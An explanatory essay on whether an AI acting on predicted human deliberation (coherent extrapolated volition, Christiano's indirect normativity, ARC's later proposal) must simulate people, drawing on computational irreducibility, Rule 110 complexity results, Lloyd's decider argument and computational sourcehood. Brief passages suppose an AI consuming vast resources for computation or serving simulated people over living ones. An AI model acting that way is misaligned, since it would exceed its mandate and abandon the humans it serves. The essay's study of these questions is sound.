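# Whether predicting human deliberation requires simulating it, and whether simulated choices are human choices

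## An AI that acts on a forecast of what humanity would decide

Some proposals for directing very capable AI systems would have an AI act on what people would decide after long deliberation, without waiting for them to deliberate. Deliberation here means the process by which a person or group weighs reasons to reach a decision. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have discussed such proposals since at least 2004. The proposals raise the computational problem of whether anyone can faithfully predict where a deliberation will end without running it. They also raise a problem of authority, which is whether a verdict reached by simulated people counts as a decision by humanity.

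### The thousand scans

Suppose that on 1 January an AI receives detailed brain scans of 1,000 people from all over the world. It has to settle a question whose answer nobody will be able to undo, such as whether to fill distant star systems with settlers or leave them as they are. (Even leaving them is irreversible for the farthest ones, since the expansion of space is carrying them out of reach.)

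The AI can wait, putting the question to the living people and letting them argue for as many years as they need. It can emulate, running the scans for 1,000 subjective years (years as the people in the computer would experience them), which takes one calendar year on hardware a thousand times faster than a brain. Or it can forecast, using a model that draws on psychology, history and the record of how past arguments fared, without running any of the 1,000 people. The model might output a 90% chance that they would leave the stars alone.

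A prediction states the outcome of a process, or the odds of each outcome, and can be made by any method. A simulation is a computation that reproduces a process by following its steps at some level of detail. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from an 18-year cycle in their records, without tracking the Moon's path. A modern program that calculates the Moon's motion in small steps simulates it, and also yields a prediction. An emulation is a simulation of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to reproduce how that person thinks and acts. A much cruder simulation of the 1,000 people might represent each as a handful of opinions that shift when neighbours disagree, and few people would suppose that anyone inside it was thinking.

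The reasons not to wait for humanity to decide are mostly practical. Living people would die before they finished arguing, and a rival may reach the star systems first. The AI could avoid the delay by asking people today and acting at once, but their descendants might find today's values terrible. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, gives the example of ancient Greeks who tell a superintelligence to aim for glorious deaths in battle. Predicting what civilisation will actually think in a thousand years would not work either. Arbital points out that the AI's own presence would change that history, and that people left to themselves might by then have blissed themselves out while trying to modify their own brains. The AI therefore has to predict what people would decide if they deliberated under good conditions,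 which they may never do.

Someone with a good enough predictor could act on humanity's predicted decision without waiting for humanity to make it. Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment* describes the basic machine, which works out what it should do and then does it.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known version of the idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. Giving Fred box A would therefore follow his request without helping him.

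Coherent extrapolated volition extends this to everybody, and to much more than one missing fact. The AI would do what people would agree on wanting if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". The last condition makes the AI's task much harder. Yudkowsky does not want the AI to extrapolate who someone would become by making decisions alone in a padded cell, so with the thousand scans it has to work out how 1,000 people would change one another by talking.

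Yudkowsky's proposal allows for both emulation and forecasting, since the AI may start from a complete readout of Fred's brain state or from an approximate model of his mind. He is more definite about what the AI should do when it predicts badly. He uses "spread" for unpredictability in the result, "muddle" for self-contradiction, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Hard questions produce a lot of spread. A Fred from a society that had never heard of AI would need years of education before he could say how to design one, and versions of Fred who had by chance taken different paths would probably design different ones.

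Where spread is high, the AI leaves options open and waits for people to decide. Predicted objections carry more weight than predicted approval. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves will value cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could follow. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. By the same rule, a 90% forecast against settling the star systems should influence the AI more than a 90% forecast in favour.

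Yudkowsky also warns that a human helper should not extrapolate a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement is final, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition over Fred's protests. Yudkowsky does not hold an AI to this rule, because he bases it on the human tendencies to extrapolate unreliably and to meddle in other people's lives for their own good. His reasons cover error and abuse, but not the possibility that Fred's say-so might matter even when the extrapolation is correct.

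The later Arbital entry reserves the proposal for builders who are already confident they can align an AI with very complicated goals, and advises against it for a first attempt.

### Christiano's definition of a goal by a hypothetical person

Yudkowsky described the procedure that turns knowledge of Fred into Fred's volition as "something complicated". Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, tried to specify such a procedure in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). Indirect normativity, a term Christiano took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means giving an AI its goal by describing a process that would work out the right goal, instead of stating the goal. Christiano also presented the idea in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, where he and his readers argued over the details. His construction goes roughly as follows.

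1. Take recordings of one person's brain, and define H as a mathematical model that accounts for them.
2. Define T, an idealised computer with no limit on speed or memory, and let H use it.
3. Let H work for as long as H likes. H can set up a pleasant place to live, create companions by emulating himself or other people, and spend any number of subjective centuries on ethics with them.
4. At the end H outputs a number, U. The AI's goal is to make U as large as possible.

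In the fourth step, the AI could raise the number even though it is the result of a fixed calculation, because H has unlimited computing power and can simulate the AI to see how it behaves before choosing the number. If the AI behaves well, that gives H a reason to choose a high number.

Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a simpler rule related to this. Let U(w) be the value a person would assign to a possible world w after an idealised process of reflection. The AI picks the action a with the greatest E[U(w) | do(a)], the average of U over the worlds that might follow if the AI did a, weighted by their probability. An AI that is unsure of U(w) can still compare these averages, because it needs only probabilities for the values U(w) might take.

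Nobody could build T, but the proposal doesn't require it, because the AI only has to reason about what the program would output, not run it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog essay about Christiano's proposal, compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define and very hard to compute exactly. The comparison is a good one, because mathematicians know things about that number without having listed the primes. The prime number theorem implies that roughly one in 9 × 10^29 of the whole numbers below the limit is prime. Christiano thought that an AI could likewise be confident that H would disapprove of torture, long before it knew what else H would conclude.

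His readers on LessWrong challenged this point. One granted that the AI need not run the program in principle, but thought it might have to in practice, and might then "eat the universe" for computing material. Another proposed a variant in which the definition of H contains a cryptographic hash of the brain recordings, a short code that cannot feasibly be reversed, along with an instruction to recover the recordings by trying every possibility. With unlimited computing power, H and U would be unchanged. Humans can still tell that H would probably disapprove of torture because they know what people are like, but an AI that had only the formula could not. Christiano argued that the AI could borrow the models that humans have of one another, or simply ask people. The second reader doubted that an AI with modest computing power could form a usable model of a person or would know what to ask.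 If borrowing does work, the AI's forecast is reliable because it draws on knowledge of actual people, and the formal definition of H contributes rather little.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects instead that somebody must choose whose brain to model, at what point in that person's life, in what surroundings and for how long, and that any of these choices may change the answer. The same objection applies to the thousand scans. A different 1,000 people, a scan on 1 July, or a limit of 500 years might each produce a different verdict, and making the computation more accurate would not help the AI determine which set-up was right.

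Christiano considered the scheme the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

### The later definition, closer to living people

Christiano later preferred another approach because he thought it unclear whether even an AI capable of gaining power could reason well about something as abstract as U, and because H's situation is so unlike real life that H might reach conclusions real people would not. Someone who finds himself next to an apparently infinite computer will soon realise that he is hypothetical, as Christiano had already remarked in the LessWrong discussion, and may then change his mind about how much hypothetical people matter. One reader there added that if human values are partly selfish, H and his companions might have the AI serve them instead of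 the biological humans outside.

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, which Christiano wrote with colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021, sketches the replacement. It assumes that people can get honest answers from an AI to plain questions about the consequences of its actions. A woman using such an AI compares the versions of herself who might exist tomorrow, such as one who has eaten and one who has missed a meal, and picks the one she would rather have decide next. That later self picks a successor in the same way, and so on down a long chain, so the woman does not have to judge the far future herself. The AI then chooses its action by predicting how much the last person in the chain would like it.

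This still involves predicting a distant person's verdict, but under the ARC document's proposal the AI need not foresee that verdict in detail. It has to understand that future people will be unhappy if they end up without power. So it keeps people safe, acquires influence on their behalf, and mostly waits for them to work out what they want done with that influence. Small errors could add up along the chain. The document accepts this risk because people living ordinary lives also run it, since what they do today shapes who will be deciding tomorrow. In a forum thread, *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, someone working on the project replied that this kind of alignment work is not a substitute for people deciding what they value. This person added that every proposal to replace the normal process of moral deliberation had seemed "really bad" to them.

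In the case of the thousand scans, an AI built on the revised definition would mostly wait. It would try to keep the star systems available and the living people free to argue, and would use forecasts mainly to protect those people while they argue. This is attractive when waiting is safe. The ARC document assumes that an AI can keep people safe fairly easily while it competes for influence. If that assumption fails, emulating and forecasting are worth considering again.

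### Two questions and four combinations of answers

The AI's forecast raises a question about prediction and a question about authority. The first is whether the AI must run the 1,000 people's deliberation to predict their verdict faithfully. The second is whether, if it does run the deliberation with emulations, the result counts as humanity deciding. Someone can answer yes or no to each.

| | The emulated verdict counts as humanity's decision | The emulated verdict does not count |
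|---|---|---|
| **Faithful prediction must run the deliberation** | No forecast that runs nobody is faithful. Emulating gives the AI the answer and the authority to act on it. | The AI can learn the answer only by emulating the deliberation, and the living people still have to decide. |
| **Faithful prediction need not run the deliberation** | A forecast can give the AI the answer, but it takes an emulation to give it the authority. | The AI can learn the answer without running anybody, and the living people still have to decide. |

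In the lower left cell, an AI that already knew the verdict might have to simulate 1,000 people for 1,000 subjective years just to ratify it. In the upper right cell, the AI may have to create 1,000 minds, with whatever suffering that involves, to get what amounts to advice. One LessWrong reader expected a person confined for life to a single moral question to become resentful or ill, and perhaps to answer wrongly out of spite. The reader expected an emulation of that person to do the same.

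### The argument that joins the two questions

There is a tempting way to get from an answer about prediction to an answer about authority.

1. A faithful prediction of the 1,000 people's verdict requires running their deliberation.
2. If the AI runs their deliberation, those people have deliberated.
3. If those people have deliberated and reached a verdict, they have decided.

Every step of this argument can be disputed, but if it holds, an AI that acts on a faithful prediction is acting on a decision that people really made, and has not bypassed anyone.

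Step 1 assumes that deliberation has something like computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome in substantially fewer steps than the process itself takes. Step 1 also depends on how strictly "faithful" is defined. An AI that must predict the exact verdict, with the reasons and the dissents, may need to simulate the whole deliberation, while an AI that needs only good probability estimates may not. People forecast one another's decisions every day without simulating anyone's brain, but they seldom forecast decisions reached after 1,000 years of argument.

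Step 2 relies on functionalism, the view that what makes something a mind is how its states are organised and interact, whatever it is made of. If functionalism is true, a faithful emulation of a scanned woman weighs reasons. Someone who thinks a mind needs a living brain will say that the AI calculated what a deliberation would have produced, but that nobody deliberated. Even a functionalist has to say whether the emulation is the woman the AI's builders scanned on 1 January or a new person who remembers being her.

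Step 3 applies the simulated verdict to real people, who spent the year doing other things, and extends it from 1,000 people to more than eight billion. A critic can say that the AI has at most hypothetical consent, meaning that people would have consented if asked, and that an irreversible act needs actual consent.

The argument also has a gap between steps 1 and 2, because "running the deliberation" can mean different things in each. The verdict on the star systems might depend only on which arguments come up, in what order, and who finds them persuasive. A simulation that tracked only those things could satisfy step 1 without containing anyone who thinks, but step 2 is plausible only for a simulation detailed enough to contain thinkers. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that predicting the verdict takes at least as much detail as creating a mind does.

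## The argument that a deliberation has no shortcut

If an AI could work out the verdict of the 1,000 scanned people with much less computing than their deliberation takes, it would not need to simulate them. The best-known reason to doubt that it could comes from the physicist Stephen Wolfram. In the 1980s he studied cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all change together, one step at a time, under a fixed rule. Some of the simplest rules produced patterns that he could find no way to predict except by applying the rule step by step.

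### Rule 110

Each cell in a row holds a 0 or a 1. Its next value depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbours, so there are eight possible situations, and a rule is a list of eight outcomes. This is Rule 110:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The lower line, read as a binary number, is 110, which gives the rule its name. In words, a 0 takes the value of the cell on its right, and a 1 stays 1 unless both its neighbours are 1. From a single 1 with endless 0s on either side, the first rows are:

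```
row 0         1
row 1        11
row 2       111
row 3      1101
row 4     11111
row 5    110001
row 6   1110011
row 7  11010111
```

The 0 in row 3 appears because the middle cell of row 2 has a 1 on each side. Reaching row 1,000 this way takes about half a million cell updates.

Other rules have a shortcut. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 exactly when its two neighbours differ. Starting from a single 1, row 1,024 contains just two 1s, each 1,024 cells from the start. Anyone who knows the pattern can write that row down at once, while a simulation needs about a million cell updates. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) sorts the simple rules by how quickly someone can compute a distant row directly, and puts a question mark next to Rule 110.

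Matthew Cook's proof that Rule 110 is universal gives a reason to expect that it has no general formula. Universality means that Rule 110 can reproduce the output of any computer, given a starting row that holds the program and its data. A quick way to find any distant row from any starting row would therefore also quickly find the results of programs in general.

Wolfram conjectured that most systems have no shortcut, and called such systems computationally irreducible. He applied this idea to people in Wolfram Science's *Responsibility*, a note to his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*. He argued that if the processes in our brains are irreducible, their outcome can seem largely free of the underlying rules, and it is reasonable to treat the processes themselves as responsible for what we do. Since those processes are part of us, we are responsible too. On this view, an AI could know every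 rule that governs the 1,000 brains and still have to let the people argue. But Wolfram's conclusion depends on brains being irreducible, and the note gives no evidence that they are.

### What a definition has to include

Zwirn (2013) pointed out in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* that Wolfram's idea also lacked a robust formal definition. Zwirn and Delahaye had found two conditions in the idea. The first is that no method finds the nth state in less time than it takes to go through all the states before it. The second is that any method that finds the nth state has to pass through the earlier ones, or something close to them.

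A method might fail the path condition without being faster. To compute 10!, the product of the numbers from 1 to 10, a machine can multiply the numbers in any order, so it can do every multiplication without producing 2!, 3! or 4!. A program could also compute a slightly altered version of each state and correct the last one at the end. To allow for this, Zwirn and Delahaye's definition requires only that any program able to compute every state must produce, in order, data from which each earlier state is quick to recover. They proved that a process meeting this definition also meets the speed condition. The path condition is related to computational sourcehood, Marius Krumm and Markus Müller's conjecture that for some processes any computation with the same outputs contains a copy of the successive states.

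If the 1,000 people's argument were irreducible in this sense, an AI forecasting its thousandth year would have to generate something from which it could easily read off the state of the debate in each earlier year. That would be very close to simulating the argument. The forecast could still take less than a thousand years, because irreducibility sets a minimum only on the number of steps, and faster hardware completes them sooner.

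The definition applies only to a program that handles every n. Zwirn and Delahaye note that for a single finite answer, the fastest program is always the one that prints the answer. If the 1,000 people would decide to leave the stars alone, a program that prints "leave" predicts their decision correctly and almost instantly. But the AI can't identify in advance which word the program should print. So a claim that deliberation is irreducible has to be about a method that works across many questions or many lengths of debate, rather than a single verdict.

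Nobody has shown that Rule 110 meets the definition. Zwirn and Delahaye proposed it as a candidate, along with familiar calculations such as writing 2^n in decimal, but left the proof as an open problem. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) described the problem as still open.

### Whether more processors would help

Computer scientists do have a weaker result about Rule 110, but it depends on an unproven assumption. If one processor updates one cell at a time, reaching row 1,000 takes half a million updates. With a processor for every cell, the whole row updates at once, so this takes 1,000 rounds. For some tasks, extra processors reduce the number of rounds far more. One processor needs almost a million additions to sum a million numbers, but half a million processors can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in 20 rounds.

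The class P contains the problems that one processor can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. The class NC contains the problems that, like the sum, a manageable number of processors can solve in a number of rounds that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the size. A problem is P-complete if it is in P and every other problem in P can be translated into it, so if one P-complete problem were in NC, every problem in P would be too. Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, proved that predicting t steps of Rule 110 is P-complete. Unless P and NC are the same class, no realistic amount of parallel hardware will reduce t rounds to anything like log t.

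Cook's proof was not enough to show this, because his construction might need exponentially more steps than the program it was running. Neary and Woods reduced the overhead to a polynomial. The difference matters for people, who can also run any program given a pencil and enough paper, because being able to run any program does not by itself make something hard to predict. *The Mirage of Universality in Cellular Automata* (2021) gives examples of automata that can carry out any computation, but so inefficiently that (on another standard assumption) predicting them a given number of steps ahead is easier than a P-complete problem.

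The theorem still stands, and it still assumes that P and NC differ, which most computer scientists believe but no one has proved. *Complexity of Fungal Automaton Prediction* (2026) shows how much the difficulty of prediction depends on the details of a rule. Its example rule is easy to predict in a single row but P-complete to predict in two dimensions.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) goes too far in concluding that computing a cell of Rule 110 requires simulating each step in sequence, because modest shortcuts exist. A computer could store what happens to the middle ten cells of every possible block of 30 after ten steps. This table of about a billion entries would let it advance ten rows per look-up. Longer jumps need much bigger tables, since every extra cell in the block doubles the size. For lattice gases, which model a fluid as particles hopping on a grid, *Lattice Gas Prediction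 is P-complete* gives a sharper limit. Again on an unproved assumption, the time a parallel computer needs has to grow at least about as fast as the square root of the number of steps. That limit would not rule out cutting a million steps to something like a thousand.

P-completeness also describes the hardest cases. It implies that some starting rows, laid out to work like electronic circuits, are hard to predict, but it leaves open whether a typical row is. A system can also be this hard to predict without containing anything that thinks. *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* shows that prediction is P-complete on grids of three or more dimensions even when each cell only adopts the majority value in its neighbourhood. If an AI modelled the 1,000 people as opinions shifting under pressure from their neighbours, it might find no good shortcut for predicting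 the model's outcome, even though nobody in the model would be deliberating.

### Lloyd's contrary decider

In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd proves a result about "deciders", systems that take in a question and work out a yes or a no. He assumes that a computer could in principle simulate the laws of physics, so people count as deciders, and so does a dog choosing between fighting and fleeing.

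The deciders and the questions are each numbered, and d(k) is decider d's answer to question k, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A perfect predictor would be a program f such that f(d,k) = d(k) whenever d reaches an answer, and f(d,k) = F, for "fail", whenever d would go on for ever. The proof starts by assuming that such a program exists.

1. Build a contrary decider, c. Given question k, it computes f(k,k), the predicted answer of decider k to question k, and gives a different one. It outputs 0 if the prediction is 1, and 1 if the prediction is 0 or F.
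2. Since c is a decider, it has a number. Ask it the question with that number.
3. If f(c,c) = 1, then c answers 0. If f(c,c) is 0 or F, then c answers 1. The prediction is wrong either way, so f cannot exist.

With only three deciders it is easy to see why this works.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decider 1** | yes | no | no |
| **Decider 2** | no | no | yes |
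| **Decider 3** | yes | yes | yes |

The answers on the diagonal are yes, no, yes. The contrary decider answers no, yes, no, so it differs from every decider in the table on at least one question. The full list is infinite and is supposed to include every decider, but the contrary decider cannot be on it for the same reason.

As it stands, the proof barely applies to the 1,000 people, because it relies on deciders that may never finish, and these people have a deadline. Lloyd therefore adds a time limit of T steps, where T depends on the lengths of d and k, and counts no answer by the limit as a no. This makes prediction possible, because a predictor can run the decider for T steps and report the result.

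But f must take longer than T to predict some decisions. Suppose it always finished within T, and define g(k) as the opposite of f(k,k). Then g would also finish within T, apart from the moment needed to flip the answer, so it would be one of the time-limited deciders that f predicts. Since f is right about all of them, g(g) = f(g,g). But g(g) is the opposite of f(g,g) by definition, which is a contradiction.

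Lloyd also states the result more strongly, writing that a predictor needs "on average" at least as much effort as the decider. The proof shows only that this is sometimes true, and its example is a decider designed to defy the predictor. Lloyd's own experience is evidence against the stronger version. For years he would study the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe, feel that he might choose anything, and order the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife always knew he would.

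The argument also applies to self-prediction. A decider who can simulate any decider, including herself, must sometimes fail to answer questions about her own future decisions. Under a time limit, no general method for answering such questions is as fast as making the decision.

Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, use a similar agent, who learns what someone has predicted she will do and does the opposite. They conclude that free will must involve something beyond physics that no computer could simulate. Their proof doesn't support this, because the contrary agent is an ordinary program that consults the predictor and reverses its output. If the predictor were computable, the agent would be too. The proof rules out a predictor that works for every agent, but it has no bearing on whether a computer could simulate a given person.

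A decider who wants to contradict a forecast also needs access to it. The AI can withhold its forecast from the living people, but Christiano's hypothetical H, who can simulate the AI, could work out the number it forecasts and output a different one. An AI that forecasts H therefore has to rely partly on H not wanting to prove it wrong.

### The time hierarchy theorem and Alice's prediction of Bob

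Lloyd adapted his proof from 1965 work by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns that led to the time hierarchy theorem. According to the theorem, computers can solve strictly more problems when they have more time. In the version that Zwirn and Delahaye use, some problems with an input of length n can be solved within about n²(log n)² steps but not within about n² steps. They infer that no machine can run every program substantially faster than an ordinary universal machine does, since the speedup is at most a factor of about (log n)².

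Lloyd showed that every fast predictor fails on some decider, though possibly a different one for each predictor. The time hierarchy theorem adds that there is a single decider for which every fast method gets at least one answer wrong, so some deciders have no worthwhile shortcut.

The theorem is also close to tight, however, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson bases an objection on this. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he argues that no such result can stop one agent, Alice, from predicting another, Bob, because Alice needs only slightly more computing power than Bob has. He notes that one program can simulate any n²-step program in n^2.0001 steps. For an input of a million symbols, n^2.0001 is about 0.14% larger than n², although a real simulator would also have fixed overheads.

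Bob could defy a prediction if he heard it, but Alice can seal it in an envelope and let him open it after he has decided. Aaronson thinks that if she could predict him reliably this way, Bob's view of himself would change as much as if he had known the predictions beforehand. Aaronson therefore sets the computational arguments aside and asks whether physics prevents Alice from learning enough about Bob's brain. In the case of the thousand scans, the AI has that information by assumption.

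Aaronson's objection defeats the claim that Bob is unpredictable, but it gives Alice no shortcut, because the program in Aaronson's example predicts by simulating. If that is the only way to predict Bob, Alice succeeds by running his deliberation on a slightly better computer, and an AI with the thousand scans would have to do the same.

### Whether the theorems apply to a particular person

People who appeal to these theorems often merge three different claims:

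- Nobody can predict themselves in general.
- No single method predicts everyone quickly.
- This person cannot be predicted quickly.

If people are deciders who can simulate deciders, as Lloyd assumes, his argument proves the claims about self-prediction and about a single method for everyone. The AI with the thousand scans faces neither problem, because it is predicting others rather than itself. Its method only has to work for 1,000 human beings on questions of the kind people argue about, not for every possible decider, including those built to thwart it.

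The relevant claim is about a particular person, and no theorem establishes it. Some deciders can't be predicted by a shortcut, but nobody has shown that the woman whom the AI's builders scanned on 1 January is one of them. Evidence about her would have to come from studying people. Aaronson once wrote a program that asked users to press G or H in any order they liked and guessed the next key from their earlier presses. It was right about 70% of the time, though many users must have felt that they were choosing freely. Pressing keys is very different from arguing about ethics for 1,000 years, so this is weak evidence by itself, but it shows that feeling free to choose either way doesn't prove that a choice can't be predicted by a shortcut.

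In *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, Azadi (2025) tries to prove that the behaviour of every autonomous agent is computationally irreducible. Azadi argues that an autonomous agent can simulate any computer, so some questions about its future are undecidable, which means that no program answers them correctly in every case. Azadi infers irreducibility from this undecidability.

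The first step of the argument is close to true by definition. In the paper's first version, Azadi defined autonomy as having the components needed to simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can reproduce the output of any other, and acknowledged that he wrote the definition to guarantee this result. The revised version requires only an internal state, actions that partly depend on it, and a two-way exchange with the environment. A thermostat with a timer has all of these but cannot simulate a computer. To rule out such cases, the theorem also requires that the agent be able to achieve arbitrary goals, which nearly restores the original definition.

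If an agent can run any program, undecidability follows, but only for questions about whether the agent will ever do something, with no time limit. The AI can determine whether the 1,000 people will have reached a verdict by the end of their thousandth subjective year by simulating them until then, so that question is decidable. Azadi concedes that the framework often assumes unbounded resources.

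Undecidability does not imply irreducibility. Azadi's proof needs a procedure for confirming that an event will never happen, but Azadi only describes what would follow "if we could also construct" one. A counterexample is a computer that does useful work only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and idles in between. Whether it will ever halt is as undecidable as for a normal computer, but finding its state after a million steps takes only 20 steps of work.

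Azadi's formal definition of irreducibility has a separate fault. It requires the shortest program that produces the outcome to be about as long as the number of steps the process takes. But a short program consisting of Rule 110's table and an instruction to keep applying it can run for any number of steps, so Rule 110 would not count as irreducible. The paper still shows that the halting problem applies to an agent able to run any program. *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (2026), which defends a different theory of agency, is more careful and acknowledges that its core account puts no lower limit on the computing needed for prediction.

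*More complex complexity*, by Beckage, Kauffman and colleagues, makes an argument about people in particular rather than deciders in general. It concludes that societies are harder to predict than physical or biological systems because their rules and possible states change, unlike those of an automaton. People notice new possibilities, and each invention makes others thinkable, as the internet did for social networks. This is a good reason to distrust a forecast of 1,000 years of argument that considers only today's options, since the people may settle on something nobody has yet thought of. But it doesn't show that the AI must simulate them to find out. Beckage and colleagues allow that prediction is possible through coarse-graining, which means redescribing a system in less detail by merging its parts into larger units. This loses information, and they expect the loss to be greater for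 societies than for anything else. An AI that needs only the verdict, or the odds of each verdict, can still use coarse-graining if the lost details would not have changed the outcome.

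## The argument that any exact prediction contains a copy of the reasoner

Suppose someone proved that no AI could predict the 1,000 people's verdict faster than they could reach it. An AI could still predict the verdict more slowly, and the proof would not show whether that prediction involved anything like the people's reasoning. Wolfram wrote in *A New Kind of Science* that, in practice, our main criterion for calling a system free is that we cannot readily predict it. Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and logician, made a related complaint about this account of free will, calling it "epistemologically correct" but "metaphysically wrong". Being hard to predict may explain why a will seems free, but it does not show that the will is free.

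The physicists Krumm and Müller started from this complaint in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (2021) and proposed a different property, computational sourcehood. They developed the idea further in the paper's 2023 revision, *Free agency and determinism*.

### John the cook

Every morning John Smith decides which of thousands of dishes to make for breakfast. Some mornings he remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. On others he makes pho in memory of his travels to Vietnam. One night some researchers perfectly scan his apartment, including his brain and body. They load the scan into a powerful computer, lock the computer in a safe, and leave it to compute what he will cook. The story assumes that physics is deterministic and that a computer can follow it exactly.

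If the computer finishes before dawn, the researchers can show John its prediction as he sits down to his omelette. If it finishes later, they can invite him to the laboratory and take the prediction out of the safe in front of him. Either way, they may be tempted to tell him that his thoughts that morning had no influence on his choice, because the prediction depended only on the state of his apartment the night before.

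Krumm and Müller think that this would be a mistake, and that the timing is irrelevant. John's freedom seems to be threatened because a machine reproduced his decision without the thoughts and feelings about his wife that he considers essential to it. If the machine really did without them, he has reason to worry even if it took a century. But if every successful computation must contain something that corresponds to those thoughts, he can regard himself as the source of the decision. Krumm and Müller suggest identifying John with the functionally relevant structures in his brain rather than with its particular matter. On that view, the safe contained another representation of John, though whether such a copy would be the same person is a further question.

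Speed matters in practice to the AI with the thousand scans, since it wants a verdict before a rival reaches the star systems. But if the AI's authority to act depends on the people having deliberated, it depends on whether the computation contains their reasoning, regardless of how fast it runs.

### The conjecture about universal machines

A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on one or more tapes, a cell at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. Its full state consists of everything on its tapes, the positions of its reading heads, and the internal state of its control unit. Krumm and Müller treat John as a Turing machine T. The input x describes his apartment and brain on the night of the scan, and the output T(x) is what he visibly does. The computer in the safe is a universal machine U. Given a description p_T of any machine T, it satisfies

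U(p_T, x) = T(x)

for every input x on which T halts. The equation concerns only the outputs, so it leaves open how U arrives at them.

The informal conjecture is that, for a large class of machines T, any universal machine U can produce T's output on most inputs only by a computation that contains exact copies of T's successive full states, at suitable times and in a suitable form. A machine with this property has computational sourcehood.

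A machine that sums the numbers from 1 to 100 by adding them one at a time does not have sourcehood. It passes through partial sums such as 1, 3, 6 and 10, but anyone can get 5,050 without producing those sums by multiplying 100 by 101 and halving the result. The multiplication is also faster, so the adding machine is not computationally irreducible either. Sourcehood is the stronger property because it would also rule out a prediction that took longer than the original process but reached the answer by an unrelated method.

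Textbook universal machines do copy the machines they reproduce. Krumm and Müller work through one that Frederick Hennie described. Its single tape holds three marker symbols, A, B and C. Between A and B is a buffer. After B comes T's table of rules, and the rest of the tape holds the contents of T's own tape, with C marking the cell that T is reading. For each step of T, the machine goes through a cycle:

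1. Copy T's current internal state and the symbol it is reading into the buffer.
2. Search the table for the rule that begins with that combination.
3. Write the new symbol on T's copied tape and move C one cell to the left or right.

Each time the machine returns to the start of its cycle, T's copied state has advanced one step. An observer could read that state by finding C in the buffer and translating the tape. If the computer in the safe works like this, something corresponding to John's thoughts about his wife occurs in it. The conjecture holds only if this is true of every universal machine, including designs that nobody has thought of.

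### A first attempt, and the wasteful machines

To make the conjecture precise, Krumm and Müller imagine an observer who watches U and applies a fixed read-out function φ to each of its full states. Most of these states are intermediate, and for them φ returns a blank. For the rest, φ returns a full state of T. U simulates T if the non-blank results are exactly T's successive states in order, and the same φ works for every input. The first formal version of the conjecture is that every universal machine simulates every Turing machine in this sense.

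The argument fails for machines that do unnecessary work. Suppose a machine T goes through a long computation to find a certain prime number on its work tape, then halts without any output, whatever its input. Adding internal states that T never uses gives infinitely many variants. We can build a universal machine that first checks whether the description it has received belongs to this family. If so, it halts at once with an empty output, which is correct. Otherwise it proceeds like Hennie's machine. This machine is universal, but it never simulates any machine in the family.

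Krumm and Müller therefore limit their second version to a large class of machines that are neither trivial nor extremely inefficient, and they leave defining that class to later work. They also require that an algorithm be able to work out φ from T's description.

The restriction has to exclude more than obviously wasteful machines. Suppose a psychologist discovered a formula that gave John's breakfast from a few facts about his evening. An engineer could build a universal machine that uses the formula when it receives John's description and simulates every other machine step by step. The class would then have to exclude John, however intelligent and efficient he was. It would also have to exclude anyone else whose outputs can be computed without simulating them. Even with a proof of the conjecture, we would therefore still have to investigate whether human outputs can be computed that way.

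### The clock and the encrypting machine

The second version also depends on which read-out functions are allowed. If the only one allowed is the function that leaves a state unchanged, a machine simulates only machines practically identical to itself, and even Hennie's machine doesn't count as a simulator. If every computable function is allowed, nearly anything counts as one.

Krumm and Müller show this with a clock machine that ignores its input and writes another 1 on its work tape at every step, without ever halting. After t steps, its full state consists of the input x and a row of t ones. Let φ be the function that reads x, counts the ones, runs T on x for that many steps and reports the state T has reached. φ maps the clock's successive states to T's successive states. By the definition, the clock therefore simulates T, and it simulates every other Turing machine in the same way,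 even though the read-out function φ does all the computation needed to find T's states.

The clock still passes if φ is limited to linear time, meaning time proportional to the size of the state it reads. After t ticks, the clock's tape holds t ones, so φ has enough time to run T for t steps. A stricter limit would not leave φ enough time to read the whole state.

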